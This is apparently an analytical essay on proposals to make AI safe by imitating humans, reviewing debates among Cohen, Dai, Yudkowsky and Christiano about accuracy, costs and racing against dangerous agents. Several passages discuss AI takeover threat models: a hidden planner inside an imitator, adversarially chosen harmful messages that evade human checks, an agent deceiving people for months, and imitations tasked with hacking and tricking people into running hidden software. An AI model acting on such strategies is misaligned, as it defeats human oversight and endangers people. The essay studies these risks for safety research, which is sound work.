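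There is an argument that the change will come fairly early. Describing a human brain takes a lot of information, so a learner that prefers short descriptions starts with little confidence in an exact copy. A clever reasoner might have a much shorter description, and could infer many facts about brains from knowledge of evolution and the wider world. But short programs can take a very long time to run, and a network has limited computation for each prediction. If that limit matters more than length, the clever reasoner loses much of its advantage. Nobody in this debate has been able to name a task or model size at which the change should happen.

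### How much do small errors matter?

Even without a hidden planner, Wei Dai expected an inaccurate imitator to be hard to make safe. He argued that far fewer possible systems are accurate human imitations than are generally intelligent, so building an accurate imitation should take more computing power and more specialized data. How much more detail about people it would require is a separate question. He also thought that an imitation would have to get human values right to be safe, whereas a dangerous agent needs to know little more about those values than that they differ from its own and that people will therefore oppose it.

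Cohen answered that moderate errors about values weren't especially dangerous, and gave four reasons.

First, an imitation can't easily know its own errors. To know how its values differed from those of real people, it would have to contain an accurate model of real people, and that model alone would be simpler than the whole imitation and make better predictions. Like the later argument about the rock, this assumes that training finds the simpler system.

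His second reason is that an error in a copied value does less harm than an error in a reward. An agent looks for whatever scores highest, so it tends to find the places where the reward is wrong. An imitation only samples from its prediction of what a person would do, so it would have to be very wrong about people to be indifferent to human life. If the clerk's imitator slightly undervalues apologies, it will send some curt letters, but an agent whose reward slightly undervalues honesty may find that lying scores higher and lie constantly.

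Cohen also expected the operators to stay in control. They could reward and punish the imitations, and would give them tasks that people can do. If everybody was reasonably content, only something very unlike a human would organize a rebellion against its own interests.

Finally, even imitations that were in charge would behave as people do, pursuing their goals lazily and with common sense.

The last reason makes it harder to find a simpler imitation that is still safe. Dai had wondered how an imitator could concentrate on people's values and strategic reasoning and ignore their irrelevant quirks. Cohen thought that most quirks were safe to ignore. But laziness, one of the traits he was relying on for safety, might easily look like a quirk.

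### Errors that somebody else chooses

Yudkowsky examined imperfect imitation in 2018 in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Christiano had proposed building a large organization out of imitated people. Yudkowsky liked that an exact copy of a trustworthy person is as trustworthy as the person, but he wanted to know how quickly a copy loses that trustworthiness as it becomes less accurate.

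He explained the protection with a program for solving a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check that the program solves cubes, but it's far harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using a computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. We have little reason to worry about hidden functions if a trustworthy person wrote the program, but no such assurance if an AI wrote it after training that rewarded only solved cubes.

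How safe an imperfect imitation is depends on the kind of error it makes. A copy of Christiano that was five IQ points duller would be nearly as safe as he is, if one could be sure that this was the only difference. Yudkowsky thought a small numerical distance between the copy's outputs and the human's offered little protection against a clever adversary. A copy that merely passes for human offers no protection against harms that a human judge can't detect.

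In his example, the organization sends a quadrillion messages, and corrupting any one of a certain billion of them would compromise its work. For each of those billion, the imitator has a one-in-a-million chance of sending a harmful substitute. This adds only about 1.4 millionths of a bit to the log loss on each of those messages, so the imitator is extremely accurate by that measure. It still sends about a thousand harmful messages.

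Finding the problem by comparing the imitator with real people is slow. In Yudkowsky's example, each comparison takes one person a day, and reaching odds of a thousand to one against the faulty predictor takes about seven million comparisons. If a single harmful message were enough for disaster, keeping the total risk to 1% would require that only about one message in 100 billion be harmful. Confirming that rate by the same method would take one person nearly two billion years.

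Cohen's information-gain bound wouldn't rule out these messages, because it limits only the divergence from people to the imitator. His later rule, which uses the lowest plausible probability, would keep the imitator from sending them unaided if the true policy was on the imitator's list.

Christiano conceded much of this. He didn't think perfect imitation was plausible and wasn't relying on it. He guessed that, under plausible assumptions, someone could devise a test that needed only a small, fixed number of comparisons for each bad predictor. His plan was to train weak imitators in which nothing was optimizing for a harmful result. They would make many mistakes and might not be competent, but the mistakes wouldn't be coordinated toward a harmful goal.

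Yudkowsky's numbers apply to an adversary that chooses which falsehood to put in which message. An ordinary error would usually be a spelling mistake or a poor decision. Imitators can therefore be fairly inaccurate and still safe if their errors are haphazard, but almost no achievable accuracy is enough if something is choosing the errors.

Making an imitation more accurate may make it more likely to contain a dangerous planner. Yudkowsky argued that imitating somebody exactly is generally harder than outperforming them. Beating the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku, for example, is easier than playing so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A machine that could convincingly pass for human in every respect would probably have to be smarter than any human, since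 it would need all of our abilities in addition to its own. Christiano agreed. If they are right, a developer who tries to make an imitation safer by making it more accurate has to train a more powerful system, and safety then depends on that system not containing a hidden planner.

### A robot that does best by failing

Accuracy also depends on how closeness is measured, and the usual measures can go badly wrong. In an example from Christiano's Arbital essay, a person stacks blocks quickly 95% of the time and otherwise fails. A robot imitating the person can stack the blocks only slowly, but it can fail just as the person does.

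The KL divergence from robot to person is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats (the 4.3 bits mentioned earlier), if the robot always fails. It is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, even once in a million trials.

The divergence from person to robot is infinite whatever else the robot does. The person stacks quickly 95% of the time and the robot never does, so the divergence includes the term 0.95 × ln(0.95/0), which is infinite.

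| Robot's behavior | KL, robot to person | KL, person to robot | Chance of doing the same as the person | Blocks stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 3.0 | infinite | 5% | never |
| Stacks slowly 95%, fails 5% | infinite | infinite | 0.25% | 95% |
| Always stacks slowly | infinite | infinite | 0 | always |

Anyone who wants the blocks stacked would choose one of the last two robots, but the first robot scores best on the measures where their scores differ.

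Log loss, which corresponds to the direction from person to robot, doesn't help. Even if we make it finite by assuming that the robot has a tiny fixed chance of stacking quickly, the loss is lowest when the robot fails the rest of the time, because the person sometimes fails but never stacks slowly.

Christiano adds that the robot is hardest to distinguish from the person when it always fails. That isn't true of every test. Suppose a judge watches one trial, which is equally likely to come from the person or the robot, and guesses which it was. The best possible judge is right 97.5% of the time, whether the robot always fails or stacks slowly in 95% of trials. On this test, being useful makes the robot neither easier nor harder to distinguish from the person.

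Cohen didn't think the example counted for much against his proposal. He said an imitator that approximates ideal prediction will learn any human ability that it's able to learn. Anyone who complains that it should simply get the task done is wishing for a safe agent. The households in his proposal also act through a keyboard, and a machine can press any key that a person can.

But the same mismatch can occur in thought. Suppose the clerk adds up invoices in his head and writes down only the total, while his imitator can add reliably only by writing out each step. An imitator that is faithful in the narrow sense will also write down only the total and often get it wrong, even though the customer would much rather have the right total with the steps shown.

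Christiano concluded that nobody can guarantee that a robot "never does anything you wouldn't do", and that in cases like this nobody should want that guarantee. The obvious remedy is to have the robot maximize something. It could infer what the person was trying to achieve and pursue that, or it could try to get a high score from a judge who rates how well its actions reproduce the intended behavior. Either remedy would get the blocks stacked but would also bring back some of the problems of agents, so Christiano still thought it was worth looking for a way to repair direct imitation.

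### Are people safe enough to copy?

Even a perfect copy is only as safe as the person would be in the same position. Cohen and Hutter rely on the fact that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. This may be because people don't want total control, or because they have never had the means to gain it. We can't determine from history how much each reason accounts for, because nobody has had the opportunity and declined it.

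Most people probably don't want to rule the world. Someone who suddenly receives ten million dollars is more likely to invest it than to gamble it on becoming a thousand times richer. But many people seek wealth and power, and some would surely take far more if they could. An imitator that works alone at human speed will lack the means to do so, as we do, but a large population of fast copies may have them.

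The second half of Cohen and Hutter's argument is stronger here, since very few rulers would want everyone dead, including their own families, but it covers only extinction. Ruling as a tyrant while keeping one's subjects alive is recognizably human behavior, so an imitation that did this could still be quite accurate.

Dai has argued that human values may fail in unfamiliar conditions for much the same reasons that machine-learning systems do. Both developed in a limited range of situations and may respond badly to situations outside that range or to inputs designed to mislead them. The LawZero paper similarly warns that AI systems with human-like drives and superhuman capabilities could be dangerous.

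The scale of Cohen's plan made this a practical worry. In the 2019 discussion he was confident that seven billion imitations, one to watch each person on Earth, would be enough to prevent dangerous AI. He thought real people could control them because their operators could see everything they did, decide what information reached them, and make them happy with a little computing time. He remarked that a dictator would dream of such arrangements. He also admitted that the plan was already close to a catastrophe if the imitations had experiences and felt imprisoned.

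Dai didn't think history offered a very robust way of holding power over so many people. He also worried that the job might corrupt the operators' own values. More accurate imitation wouldn't reduce that risk, because the operators are already real people.

Cohen answered by asking what the real households would do if the system called them in at a strange moment, perhaps after they had seen evidence that they were simulations. He didn't expect people who started out well-adjusted to kill everyone, however strange things became. He may well be right, but he was predicting how people would act in circumstances nobody has yet experienced.

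## Must an imitator model people in more detail than an agent does?

Even if people are safe to copy and can be copied accurately, doing so may take too many resources. Yudkowsky mentioned in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* that perfect imitation would take a great deal of resources. Wei Dai couldn't find the argument behind that remark, so he offered two of his own in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*.

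The first was about how engineers would find an accurate imitation. Dai expected them to create a general agent by running a crude, inefficient learning method at great expense until it produced a much better learner. That learner could then learn what it needed about people from its own observations, without much data. But an imitator has to match people closely, so he thought the crude method would have to learn about them directly, from a large record of human behavior.

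Cohen replied that this compared a clever agent with a stupid predictor. If a compute-intensive search can produce a clever learner that plans, it can also produce a clever learner that only predicts, and engineers can then give that learner data on human behavior. The predictor might be easier to find, because an agent has to predict as well as plan. Language models fit his account fairly well, since a base model learns to predict text in general before anyone asks it to continue a particular person's letter.

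Dai then asked how anyone could know that a predictor found this way, which might be too convoluted to understand, would react to unfamiliar situations as a person would. That's a serious worry about safety, but it doesn't show that the predictor would need more resources. His second argument does concern resources, and Cohen had more trouble with it.

### The argument about detail

Dai made this argument over several comments. It can be set out as follows.

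1. An agent models people only as closely as its task requires.
2. An imitator's training scores it on everything the demonstrator does, whether or not it matters to the task.
3. Most of the tasks we might want an AI to do require little detail about people.
4. Nobody knows which details an imitator can safely leave out.
5. An imitator therefore has to pay for details that its task doesn't use, and an agent can do most tasks more cheaply.

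An agent that plans deliveries for the furniture shop needs to know a few things about people, such as when customers are usually at home. An imitator of the shop's dispatcher also has to predict that he sends the first van north because he used to live there, and that he mixes up addresses after lunch. Dai's own examples were errors caused by quirks of human physiology and psychology, and pictures that influence an unrelated decision by triggering a memory.

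The fourth premise is needed because a designer who knew which details were safe to drop could simply drop them.

Dai was fairly confident that an accurate imitation would take more compute to train, but less sure that it would take more to run. His one argument for the second claim was that accurate imitations are so rare among possible systems that designers have less room to choose a fast one. For example, fewer programs can reproduce a dispatcher's delivery plans than can produce good plans, so a shop that wants the dispatcher's plans may have to use a slower program.

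In an ordinary neural network the two costs are linked, because every prediction uses the parameters that store the dispatcher's quirks. The running cost could also matter more, because developers train a system once but pay to run every copy, and Cohen's plan might need billions of copies.

### Two features and room for one

To see what the argument requires, suppose a model of a clerk who answers a shop's letters has room for one more feature, and either of two features would take up the same capacity. One is how he approaches the task, meaning how he judges whether a complaint is justified. The other is his personal quirks, such as his pet phrases and his habit of apologizing twice.

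| Feature | Saving in log loss per action | Gain in reward per action |
|---|---|---|
| Approach to the task | 0.2 bits | 1 |
| Personal quirks | 1.0 bit | 0 |

An imitator that has room for only one feature and is trained on log loss learns the clerk's quirks, so it sounds like the clerk but judges complaints badly. An agent trained on the reward learns the approach to judging complaints instead. With room for both features, the imitator would judge complaints as well as the agent does, but it would need twice as much capacity for them as the agent needs for one.

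If learning the approach instead saved 1.0 bit and learning the quirks saved 0.2 bits, both systems would learn the approach first. The imitator would then not need to learn anything extra to do the task.

When there are more features, an imitator does best to learn them in order of the log loss each saves per unit of resources, assuming that the savings add up. It has to learn every higher-ranked feature before it learns the approach. If nine quirks each save 0.3 bits and take the same resources to learn as the approach, the imitator has to learn ten features to get the one that the agent learns.

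The order also depends on how often a feature is useful. Suppose the clerk can recognize a forged receipt, which arrives with one letter in 200, and that knowing this improves the prediction of his reply to such a letter by 4 bits. The average improvement over all his letters is only 0.02 bits. Learning a pet phrase that improves the prediction of every reply by half a bit helps 25 times as much, so the phrase ranks higher if it is equally hard to learn. But if each forgery costs the shop $400, recognizing forgeries is worth an average of $2 a letter, and an agent has a strong reason to learn to do it, provided that the shop eventually discovers its losses.

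### Does the task determine most of what people do?

Cohen first answered that he didn't see why an agent would have more flexibility. A predictor models what is relevant to the sequence it predicts, just as an agent models what is relevant to its goals. Designers can also tune the predictor's trade-off between accuracy and speed.

Dai replied that an imitator has to model people in full detail whatever its use. The two-feature example supports his point about tuning. A designer who makes the model smaller or faster controls how much it gets wrong, but log loss still determines which things it gets wrong. If modeling the quirks reduces the loss more than modeling the approach does, a smaller model loses the approach first.

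Cohen's better answer was in effect that the savings are the other way round. He argued that while people are doing a task, the task and a human way of approaching it mainly determine their behavior. Once an imitator is accurate enough, most of its remaining errors should therefore involve harmless quirks. He conceded that Dai's effect probably existed but expected it to be small.

How much a quirk adds to what an imitator must model depends on how predictable it is and how much capacity it takes to learn. If the clerk's tone depends on how he slept, and the record doesn't reveal that, the variation is part of the entropy and takes up no capacity. A pet phrase at the end of every letter is predictable but takes up very little. A memory that a certain kind of picture triggers twice a year may take up a lot, but learning it barely improves prediction, so a model with limited capacity won't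 learn it. Dai's argument is supported by quirks that are predictable and common and that take a lot of capacity to learn, and it isn't obvious that people have many of these.

However, the clerk's decision on a refund has an entropy of only 0.81 bits, while the wording of the letter might have hundreds, so most of the loss comes from the wording. Much of the wording depends on the case, as Cohen would expect, but even a small share that depends on the clerk's style could add more to the loss than the decision does.

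Everyone shares some biases, and these are obvious in a record of routine work. Cohen expected that an agent trying to take over the world would have to model them too. He also thought they would be easy to model, because they would follow naturally from a model of people who take obvious shortcuts to save time and memory. An imitator therefore needs less extra modeling when compared with an agent that has to deal with people, but a system that plans warehouse shelves can do without any such model.

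Dai didn't answer this directly, but asked Cohen to describe the imitations he had in mind, including whether they would have childhood memories. Cohen said that good enough imitations would, although the memories would be false. But he thought that if none of the recorded tasks involved conversation, an imitation might fail to act like a person when asked about its childhood. He also thought a less accurate imitation might leave out the household's leisure time and still behave at work like someone well rested.

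"Full detail" is therefore too strong, because an imitator needs only the details that affect the recorded actions. Whoever chooses the tasks has some control over which details those are, and this control helps most when the tasks are narrow. A household that has to write, converse and manage others will reveal much more of itself in its actions, so the imitator will have to model more.

### Fewer situations and no planning

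Cohen's other replies were about work that an agent has to do and an imitator doesn't. He pointed out that an imitator has to model people only in the situations they will meet. If somebody shows the household a video and asks whether anything looks suspicious, the imitator doesn't have to work out what the household's members would do if they were running an espionage service. An agent also has to consider situations that never arise, because it chooses between actions by predicting what would follow from each.

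An agent answering a customer's complaint might compare a refund, a discount and a refusal by predicting how the customer would react to each. An imitator of a human clerk only has to predict which reply the clerk would send.

Dai said he didn't understand how this addressed his concern. Cohen had shown that an imitator may have fewer situations to model, but Dai's concern was how much detail it needs in each one. In the example, the agent needs only the chance that the customer will order again after each possible reply, while the imitator needs a probability for every word the clerk might write. An agent could therefore have a thousand situations to consider and still need less detail overall.

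An agent that learns by reinforcement may not need an explicit model of these alternatives. It needs many trials instead, which may be easy to run in a simulator but difficult to run with real customers.

Cohen also argued that an agent has to model the world, including the people in it, while an imitator has to model only a household. The household's actions depend on what its members believe about the world, so the imitator needs some knowledge of the world too. He first concluded that the two jobs were about equally hard, and later that the agent's was probably larger, since even the parts of the world relevant to its goals extend well beyond a few people.

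That seems right for an agent with very broad goals, but a chess program only has to model a chessboard. Cohen conceded much of Dai's case about narrow tasks. He accepted that reinforcement learning needs far less intelligence and data than imitation for tasks like chess, which involve no modeling of people. He thought its advantage was smaller in driving, where the main remaining difficulty was modeling people in fairly rare situations. But he still thought an agent would need a good model of human strategic reasoning to take over the world, which affects whether a useful imitator or a dangerous agent would arrive first.

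Finally, the agent also has to plan. Cohen said that if modeling the world is about as hard as modeling the household, any time the agent spends planning makes it slower than the imitator. Planning against an opponent can be very slow. If each side has ten options at each turn, three turns each give a million possible sequences, and every further turn by either side multiplies that by ten. Cohen compared the general problem to what computer scientists call PSPACE-complete problems, for which all known methods can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. But he acknowledged that a planner can use rules of thumb and needn't find the best plan.

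Dai didn't reply to this point, but a reply is available. People plan, so an imitator has to predict the results of their planning. It can do that by planning in a similar way, which takes time, or by learning shortcuts that lead to the same plans, though an agent could learn those shortcuts too. But an agent can also stop planning when further thought isn't worthwhile, while the imitator has to match the clerk's plan even when he has spent an hour on something trivial.

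### A person inside a model of another person

Dai also compared the two systems on persuading a particular person to do something, a task that does depend on knowing people. He supposed that each system could model one person perfectly. The agent models the target and tests messages on that model until it finds one that works. The imitator models its trainer, the person whose behavior it copies, so its only model of the target is the one in the trainer's mind.

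In an invented case with three possible messages, the results might be as follows.

| Message | Real chance that the target agrees | Trainer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 15% |
| B | 20% | 30% |
| C | 40% | 25% |

The trainer would send B, so a perfect imitator also sends B and succeeds 20% of the time, while the agent sends C and succeeds 40%. Better imitation doesn't help, because the imitator is copying the trainer's mistake. Dai added that in Cohen's design the imitated trainer would also keep losing long-term memories, which would make the estimates worse.

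This case doesn't rely on the third premise, since the task requires detail about a person. The imitator has plenty of detail, but most of it is about someone other than the person the task concerns.

Dai didn't think the example was conclusive. Cohen agreed that an ideal agent would do much better than his system at an arbitrary task like this one. He said his plan needed only human-level performance, and that the important comparison was between the dates when the two kinds of system would become available.

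Dai suggested giving the imitated people a separate predictor to test possible actions with, and Cohen agreed. A trainer who could test the messages on a good model of the target would send C, and so would the imitator. But someone would then have to build the predictor too, so the imitator's success would no longer come from imitation alone.

### Is it harder to predict text than to write it?

Dai's second premise concerns what the training score rewards. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that a language model's training score keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. A model trained to predict internet text may have a harder task than the people who wrote it.

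Yudkowsky gave the example of a list in which each line contains the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer can choose 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest of the line. He didn't expect language models to be able to do this with large primes. News stories and the results sections of scientific papers are similarly difficult, because their writers had learned what happened, while a predictor may have to work it out.

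Predicting a mistake can also take more skill than making one. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows somebody well enough to guess his errors and act them out without being equally error-prone. In an extreme example, somebody makes up a string of nonsense words, and a very powerful mind gives the last one, "mongo", a probability of 20%, which is a log loss of 2.3 bits. A weaker predictor that treats 100,000 nonsense words as equally likely has a loss of 16.6 bits on that word. The lower loss is a large reward for knowledge that would be useless in almost any job.

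This supports the second premise, because log loss keeps rewarding detail long after it has stopped being useful. The actress also illustrates the waste Dai had in mind. A system that predicts the clerk's arithmetic mistakes may be able to do the sums correctly, but it uses that ability to write down the wrong total.

But a limited model may not use its capacity on such details. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one critic objected that a prediction task has no definite difficulty until someone specifies how well the system has to do it. The critic added that the human brain also predicts what it will see and hear, and that doing this perfectly would be about as hard as predicting all text perfectly. Yudkowsky answered that he was replying to people who thought a system trained on human text couldn't become smarter than the text, and that he hadn't meant to compare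 the tasks in the abstract.

Learning his hardest examples would also be a poor use of a model's limited capacity. Suppose one token in ten million is a large prime factor of this kind, and being able to find it would save 30 bits each time. The average saving is three millionths of a bit per token. Almost any common habit of English would save more and take less capacity to learn, so the model would learn that first.

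The claim also applies better to language models than to the imitator Cohen proposed. A language model has to predict everything on the page, including the results of an experiment. Cohen's system predicts only what the household does at the keyboard, and gets everything else as observations. If an experimental result or a piece of news appears on the household's screen before they type it, the system doesn't have to work it out. It would still have to predict any nonsense words they type.

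A year earlier, Yudkowsky had made nearly the opposite complaint, that text contains too little information. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that words expose only part of the surface of human thought, and that nobody can put the rest into a dataset. He concluded that it was "hard and probably impossible" to train a powerful system entirely by imitating human words, unless the system was powerful enough to contain inner intelligences that figured out the humans. He thought such a system would no longer really be working as imitated human thought.

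The two claims fit together if a model has to reconstruct the thinking behind the words in order to predict them. Suppose the clerk suspects a customer is lying and writes only, "Please send us the receipt." To predict when he will ask for receipts, an imitator has to infer his suspicions from a record that never mentions them. That takes more data or more computing power than copying something he did openly. An agent rewarded for catching fraud doesn't have to know what made the clerk suspicious, because it can find its own signs of fraud.

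Yudkowsky's word "impossible" seems too strong as an argument about the resources imitation requires. People write down some of their reasoning, in textbooks and in the comments of computer programs, and a predictor may produce the same words by a different process. He allows for the second possibility in his exception. Such a predictor could be fully competitive, and his objection would then be that it isn't safe in the way a person is.

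### Scoring only what matters

If log loss rewards the wrong details, the obvious remedy is to change the scoring rule. In *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, an Arbital page, jessicat (2016) noted that imitating a person in every respect would be inefficient and suggested scoring rules that emphasize the respects that matter.

One suggestion is to match only certain averages of the person's behavior. Suppose a person answers a question with a number. The system learns to predict a bell curve that gives the person's real answers a high probability, then answers by drawing a number from that curve. This copies the mean and spread of the person's answers but nothing else about them.

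The danger is clear when the clerk is deciding how much compensation to offer. Suppose he offers $10 half the time and $30 the other half, so the mean is $20 and the standard deviation is $10. Sampling from a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation will mostly produce amounts he never offers, such as $23.71. About once in 44 letters, it will produce a negative amount, which would mean asking a customer with a scratched table to pay the shop.

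A more elaborate version of the idea models the person as pursuing a reward imperfectly. The system infers which reward best explains the person's actions, then pursues that reward with a similar amount of random error. This could take much less computation than a full model of the person. But it effectively makes the system an agent, and only the random error and the accuracy of the inferred reward keep its behavior close to a human's.

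jessicat's other suggestion is to add a second score to log loss. Both have to be *proper scoring rules*, which means that a predictor gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The sum of two such rules is also proper, so a perfect imitator would still get the best possible total. The second score only changes what an imperfect imitator learns first.

In the two-feature example, suppose a second score measures only whether the system predicts the clerk's decisions. Knowing his approach improves this score by 0.5 bits per action, and knowing his quirks doesn't improve it. If the second score has a weight of 2, the approach is worth 0.2 + (2 × 0.5) = 1.2 bits, more than the 1.0 bit for the quirks. With any weight above 1.6, the imitator would learn the approach first.

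This is a neat answer to Dai's question about how to focus a predictor on the relevant parts of a person. Designers could get a similar effect by recording only the clerk's decisions and announcing them in standard letters, so that the system would never have to predict his phrasing. That would work for refunds, but not for a job like programming, where the text is the product.

Someone still has to decide what matters, which brings back the fourth premise. jessicat warned that it was unclear how safe such an imitator would be, because it might be dangerous wherever it did the task differently from a person. Cohen called the ideas interesting but said they concerned a problem he was setting aside, which was how to approximate ideal prediction feasibly. The argument about detail depends on that problem.

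Leaving out a harmless quirk can also have side effects. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2023 post, crediting the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argued that a language model treats its own earlier text as though a person had written it. If the model mistakenly writes in a chess commentary that the queen was captured, it continues as though that were true, and its later moves get worse.

The same could happen with a missing quirk. Suppose that a generous clerk uses a certain phrase in 60% of his letters and a strict clerk uses it in 20%. A system that imitates the generous clerk but leaves out the phrase will soon have written five letters without it. If the system has no other clue and starts with even odds, the strict clerk is now 32 times as likely as the generous one to be the writer, and the system will start to refuse refunds. Cohen's household numbers would prevent this mistake, because they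 identify the person the system is supposed to imitate. They wouldn't help if the missing quirk were evidence of the person's mood or plans.

### When the argument holds

Dai's argument is strongest when the builders lack the computing power to model everything. A company with computing power to spare can let its imitator learn both the approach and the quirks. It might accept a safer system that costs twice as much, but probably not one that costs a thousand times as much. Neither Dai nor Cohen estimated how many times more an imitator would cost.

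The ratio depends on how much an imitator has to learn before it learns what the task requires. It will be large if people have many predictable habits that are irrelevant to the task, and learning those habits reduces log loss more, for the resources used, than learning how people approach the task. It will be close to one if Cohen is right that the task determines most of what people do. The ratio may vary from task to task, and experiments with games give some evidence about it.

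The imitator also has to be compared with an agent that can do as many jobs. If an imitator that can do any office job costs 100 units to train, and a specialized agent that can do only one costs 5, training the imitator is cheaper for anyone who needs more than 20 different jobs done. Dai was thinking of a general agent, which would also spread its costs over many jobs. His argument about training is weaker when applied to specialized agents, though each might still be cheaper to run than the imitator.

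Finally, the work has to require little knowledge of people. An agent that negotiates or gives advice needs much of the detail an imitator learns, so its advantage in efficiency will be smaller. But in such work the imitator has the other handicap Dai described, because it understands the people it deals with only as well as its demonstrator does.

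## Which would arrive first, a useful imitator or a dangerous agent?

Cohen's plan depends on imitators arriving before a dangerous AI does. An imitator that takes more training than an agent can still arrive first if its developers have enough extra computing power. In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen and Dai discussed whether a careful team could build an imitator first.

### Training and computing power

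Cohen compared ideal versions of the two systems, both of which need some amount of training, h, to predict people well. The imitator becomes useful after h, and the agent becomes dangerous after h + d, where d is the further training it needs before it can take over the world. Cohen thought d was much smaller than h, because he expected modeling people, especially their politics and strategy, to be the hardest part of both jobs.

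Cohen first said that the plan's prospects depended on whether d was much smaller than h. When Dai asked why, Cohen realized that he had mistakenly counted h + d for the careful team, which needs only h. His argument requires only that d is greater than zero, because the agent's builders must then do more training with less computing power.

Let f be the careful team's computing power divided by that of the best-equipped reckless team. Suppose that h is 10 units, d is 1, f is 5, and the reckless team completes one unit of training a month. The careful team finishes its imitator after 10 ÷ 5 = 2 months, and the reckless team's agent becomes dangerous after 11 months.

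Dai objected that an agent may not need to predict people so well. Let a be the training it needs to model people closely enough to be dangerous. The imitator arrives first if:

h / f < a + d

Cohen assumes for this comparison that a equals h. If a is only 3, the agent becomes dangerous after four months, so the careful team's lead shrinks from nine months to two. If f is below 2.5, the agent arrives first.

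| f | Imitator ready (months) | Lead if the agent is dangerous at 11 | Lead if the agent is dangerous at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | −6 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 3 |

The dispute is therefore about the size of a. Dai argued that killing everyone probably doesn't require a very accurate model of people, and that developers would be tempted to release an agent without one for jobs that didn't need it. Cohen thought an agent would have to predict how people would respond to its approaches and work out how to fool them when they grew suspicious, so it would have to model "the smart part of the human", as an imitator does. He suggested that this might be the crux of their disagreement. Dai granted the point for the sake of argument, though he still saw a risk that an agent could manage without such a model.

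Neither had a way to measure *a*. Cohen's view is more convincing for a takeover that depends on deceiving people for months. An agent that could do enough damage before anybody noticed would need to know much less about people.

Cohen also assumed that practical systems would preserve the ratio between the ideal ones. That may not hold, and one reason is that more computing power doesn't make people type faster. A commenter asked whether the recordings would take an enormous amount of time, and Cohen agreed but said that people could start now. If recording took three months and training couldn't begin until it was finished, the imitator in the example would be ready after five months. That would be early enough if the agent became dangerous at 11 months, but too late if it became dangerous at four.

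The lead also shrinks if somebody publishes a model that already predicts people well, and developers now publish base models that do this to some extent. The reckless team can then skip most of h. In the example, only d would remain, and because d is small, the team's agent would be dangerous within a month, however much computing power the careful team had.

We can't assume that f is large either. The research organization Epoch AI tracks the computing power of five leading developers in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so a careful company at the frontier would have several large rivals. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top laboratories, and a reckless team might be able to buy or rent some of it.

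### How many copies would be enough?

Building a useful imitator first helps only if the careful team can run enough copies of it to stop the dangerous agent. Cohen's estimate of seven billion copies included some leeway, because he thought one copy could realistically watch ten people. He thought a discussion might convince him that 1,000 copies would be enough, or that 10 could earn enough money to pay for a rapidly growing population of copies. But he wasn't yet ready to defend any number low enough to make the plan obviously workable.

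His first estimate of how many imitators the careful team could run was very low. An imitator that keeps learning while it works needs computing power for training as well as for acting. The team could split its computing power among f such imitators, giving each as much as the reckless team has. They would become competent shortly before the reckless team's agent took over. In the example, the careful team would have five imitators in month 10 and face a dangerous agent in month 11.

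A developer can run many more copies of an imitator once it is frozen, because the chips that trained it are then free to run it. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips but need only a few dozen to run one instance of it. A company that trained on 30,000 chips and needed 30 for each instance could run 1,000 instances. Cohen thought an imitator that kept learning could get part of this benefit by updating less and less often. It could also gradually shift its computing power from searching for better candidate policies to running copies of the best one so far.

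Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated the size of an AI workforce by dividing the text a company's models process in a day by the amount a person gets through in a day of reading, thinking and writing. The Epoch AI analysis includes a figure of about 7 million workers, though its abstract gives tens of millions. If each could watch ten people, 7 million workers could watch 70 million, or 1% of Cohen's seven billion. But the estimate covers only the narrow set of tasks the models could already do, and those models weren't pure imitators.

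AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for AI development, predicts much larger numbers. It expects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its computing power. On all of its computing power, the copies could do the work of about 830 million people, which is enough to watch more than seven billion people if each watcher is assigned ten. But the copies in this forecast are superintelligent. If they are also agents, imitators that reached those numbers at the same date would be too late.

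### Growth paid for by the copies

Cohen's plan was to grow the population from 10 copies by having some of them make money and spend it on more computing power. Dai asked why this would be fast enough. Cohen said the answer depended on how many times the population could double during the careful team's lead, and that he had no opinion on the rate.

Going from 10 copies to 1,000 takes between six and seven doublings, and going from 10 to seven billion takes more than 29. If the population doubled every month, 10 copies would become 5,120 over the nine-month lead in the example, but only 40 over a two-month lead. The size of a therefore affects both which arrives first and how many imitators there are when the agent arrives.

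Dai then pointed out that the reckless team could start earning sooner. Many jobs don't require a detailed model of people, so an agent could do them profitably with less computing power than an imitator needs. The team could then spend the profits on its own doublings. Cohen called this a good point and didn't dispute it.

The effect could be large. Suppose the reckless team has a profitable agent after one month and doubles its computing power every month from then on. It completes one unit of training in the first month, two in the second and four in the third, and reaches 11 units halfway through the fourth. The careful team's lead falls from nine months to a month and a half, even if Cohen is right that the agent needs a full model of people. If he is wrong and four units are enough, the lead is about a week.

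The careful team could respond by running profitable agents of its own, in jobs such as planning warehouse shelves. It would then need to tell which agents are harmless, and would be relying on something other than imitation to win the race.

Cohen's list of possible tasks for the copies included hacking and tricking people into running hidden software. Dai asked how copies with only human abilities would overcome other people's defenses, and doubted that anyone could establish such control over the world without starting a war they might lose. Cohen guessed that a few dozen people could work out the details in a year. Dai was quite skeptical, but no more so than about other safety proposals, and thought the idea might deserve a place among several proposals.

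### Managing imitated people

Cohen proposed controlling the copies by sending messages that would act as rewards and punishments. During recording, the operators would make certain messages correspond to real events in the household. For example, if a good dinner always followed a message promising one, the household would learn to value the message, and an accurate imitation would respond to it in the same way. The operators could then reward a copy by sending the message, without providing any dinner. Punishments would work similarly.

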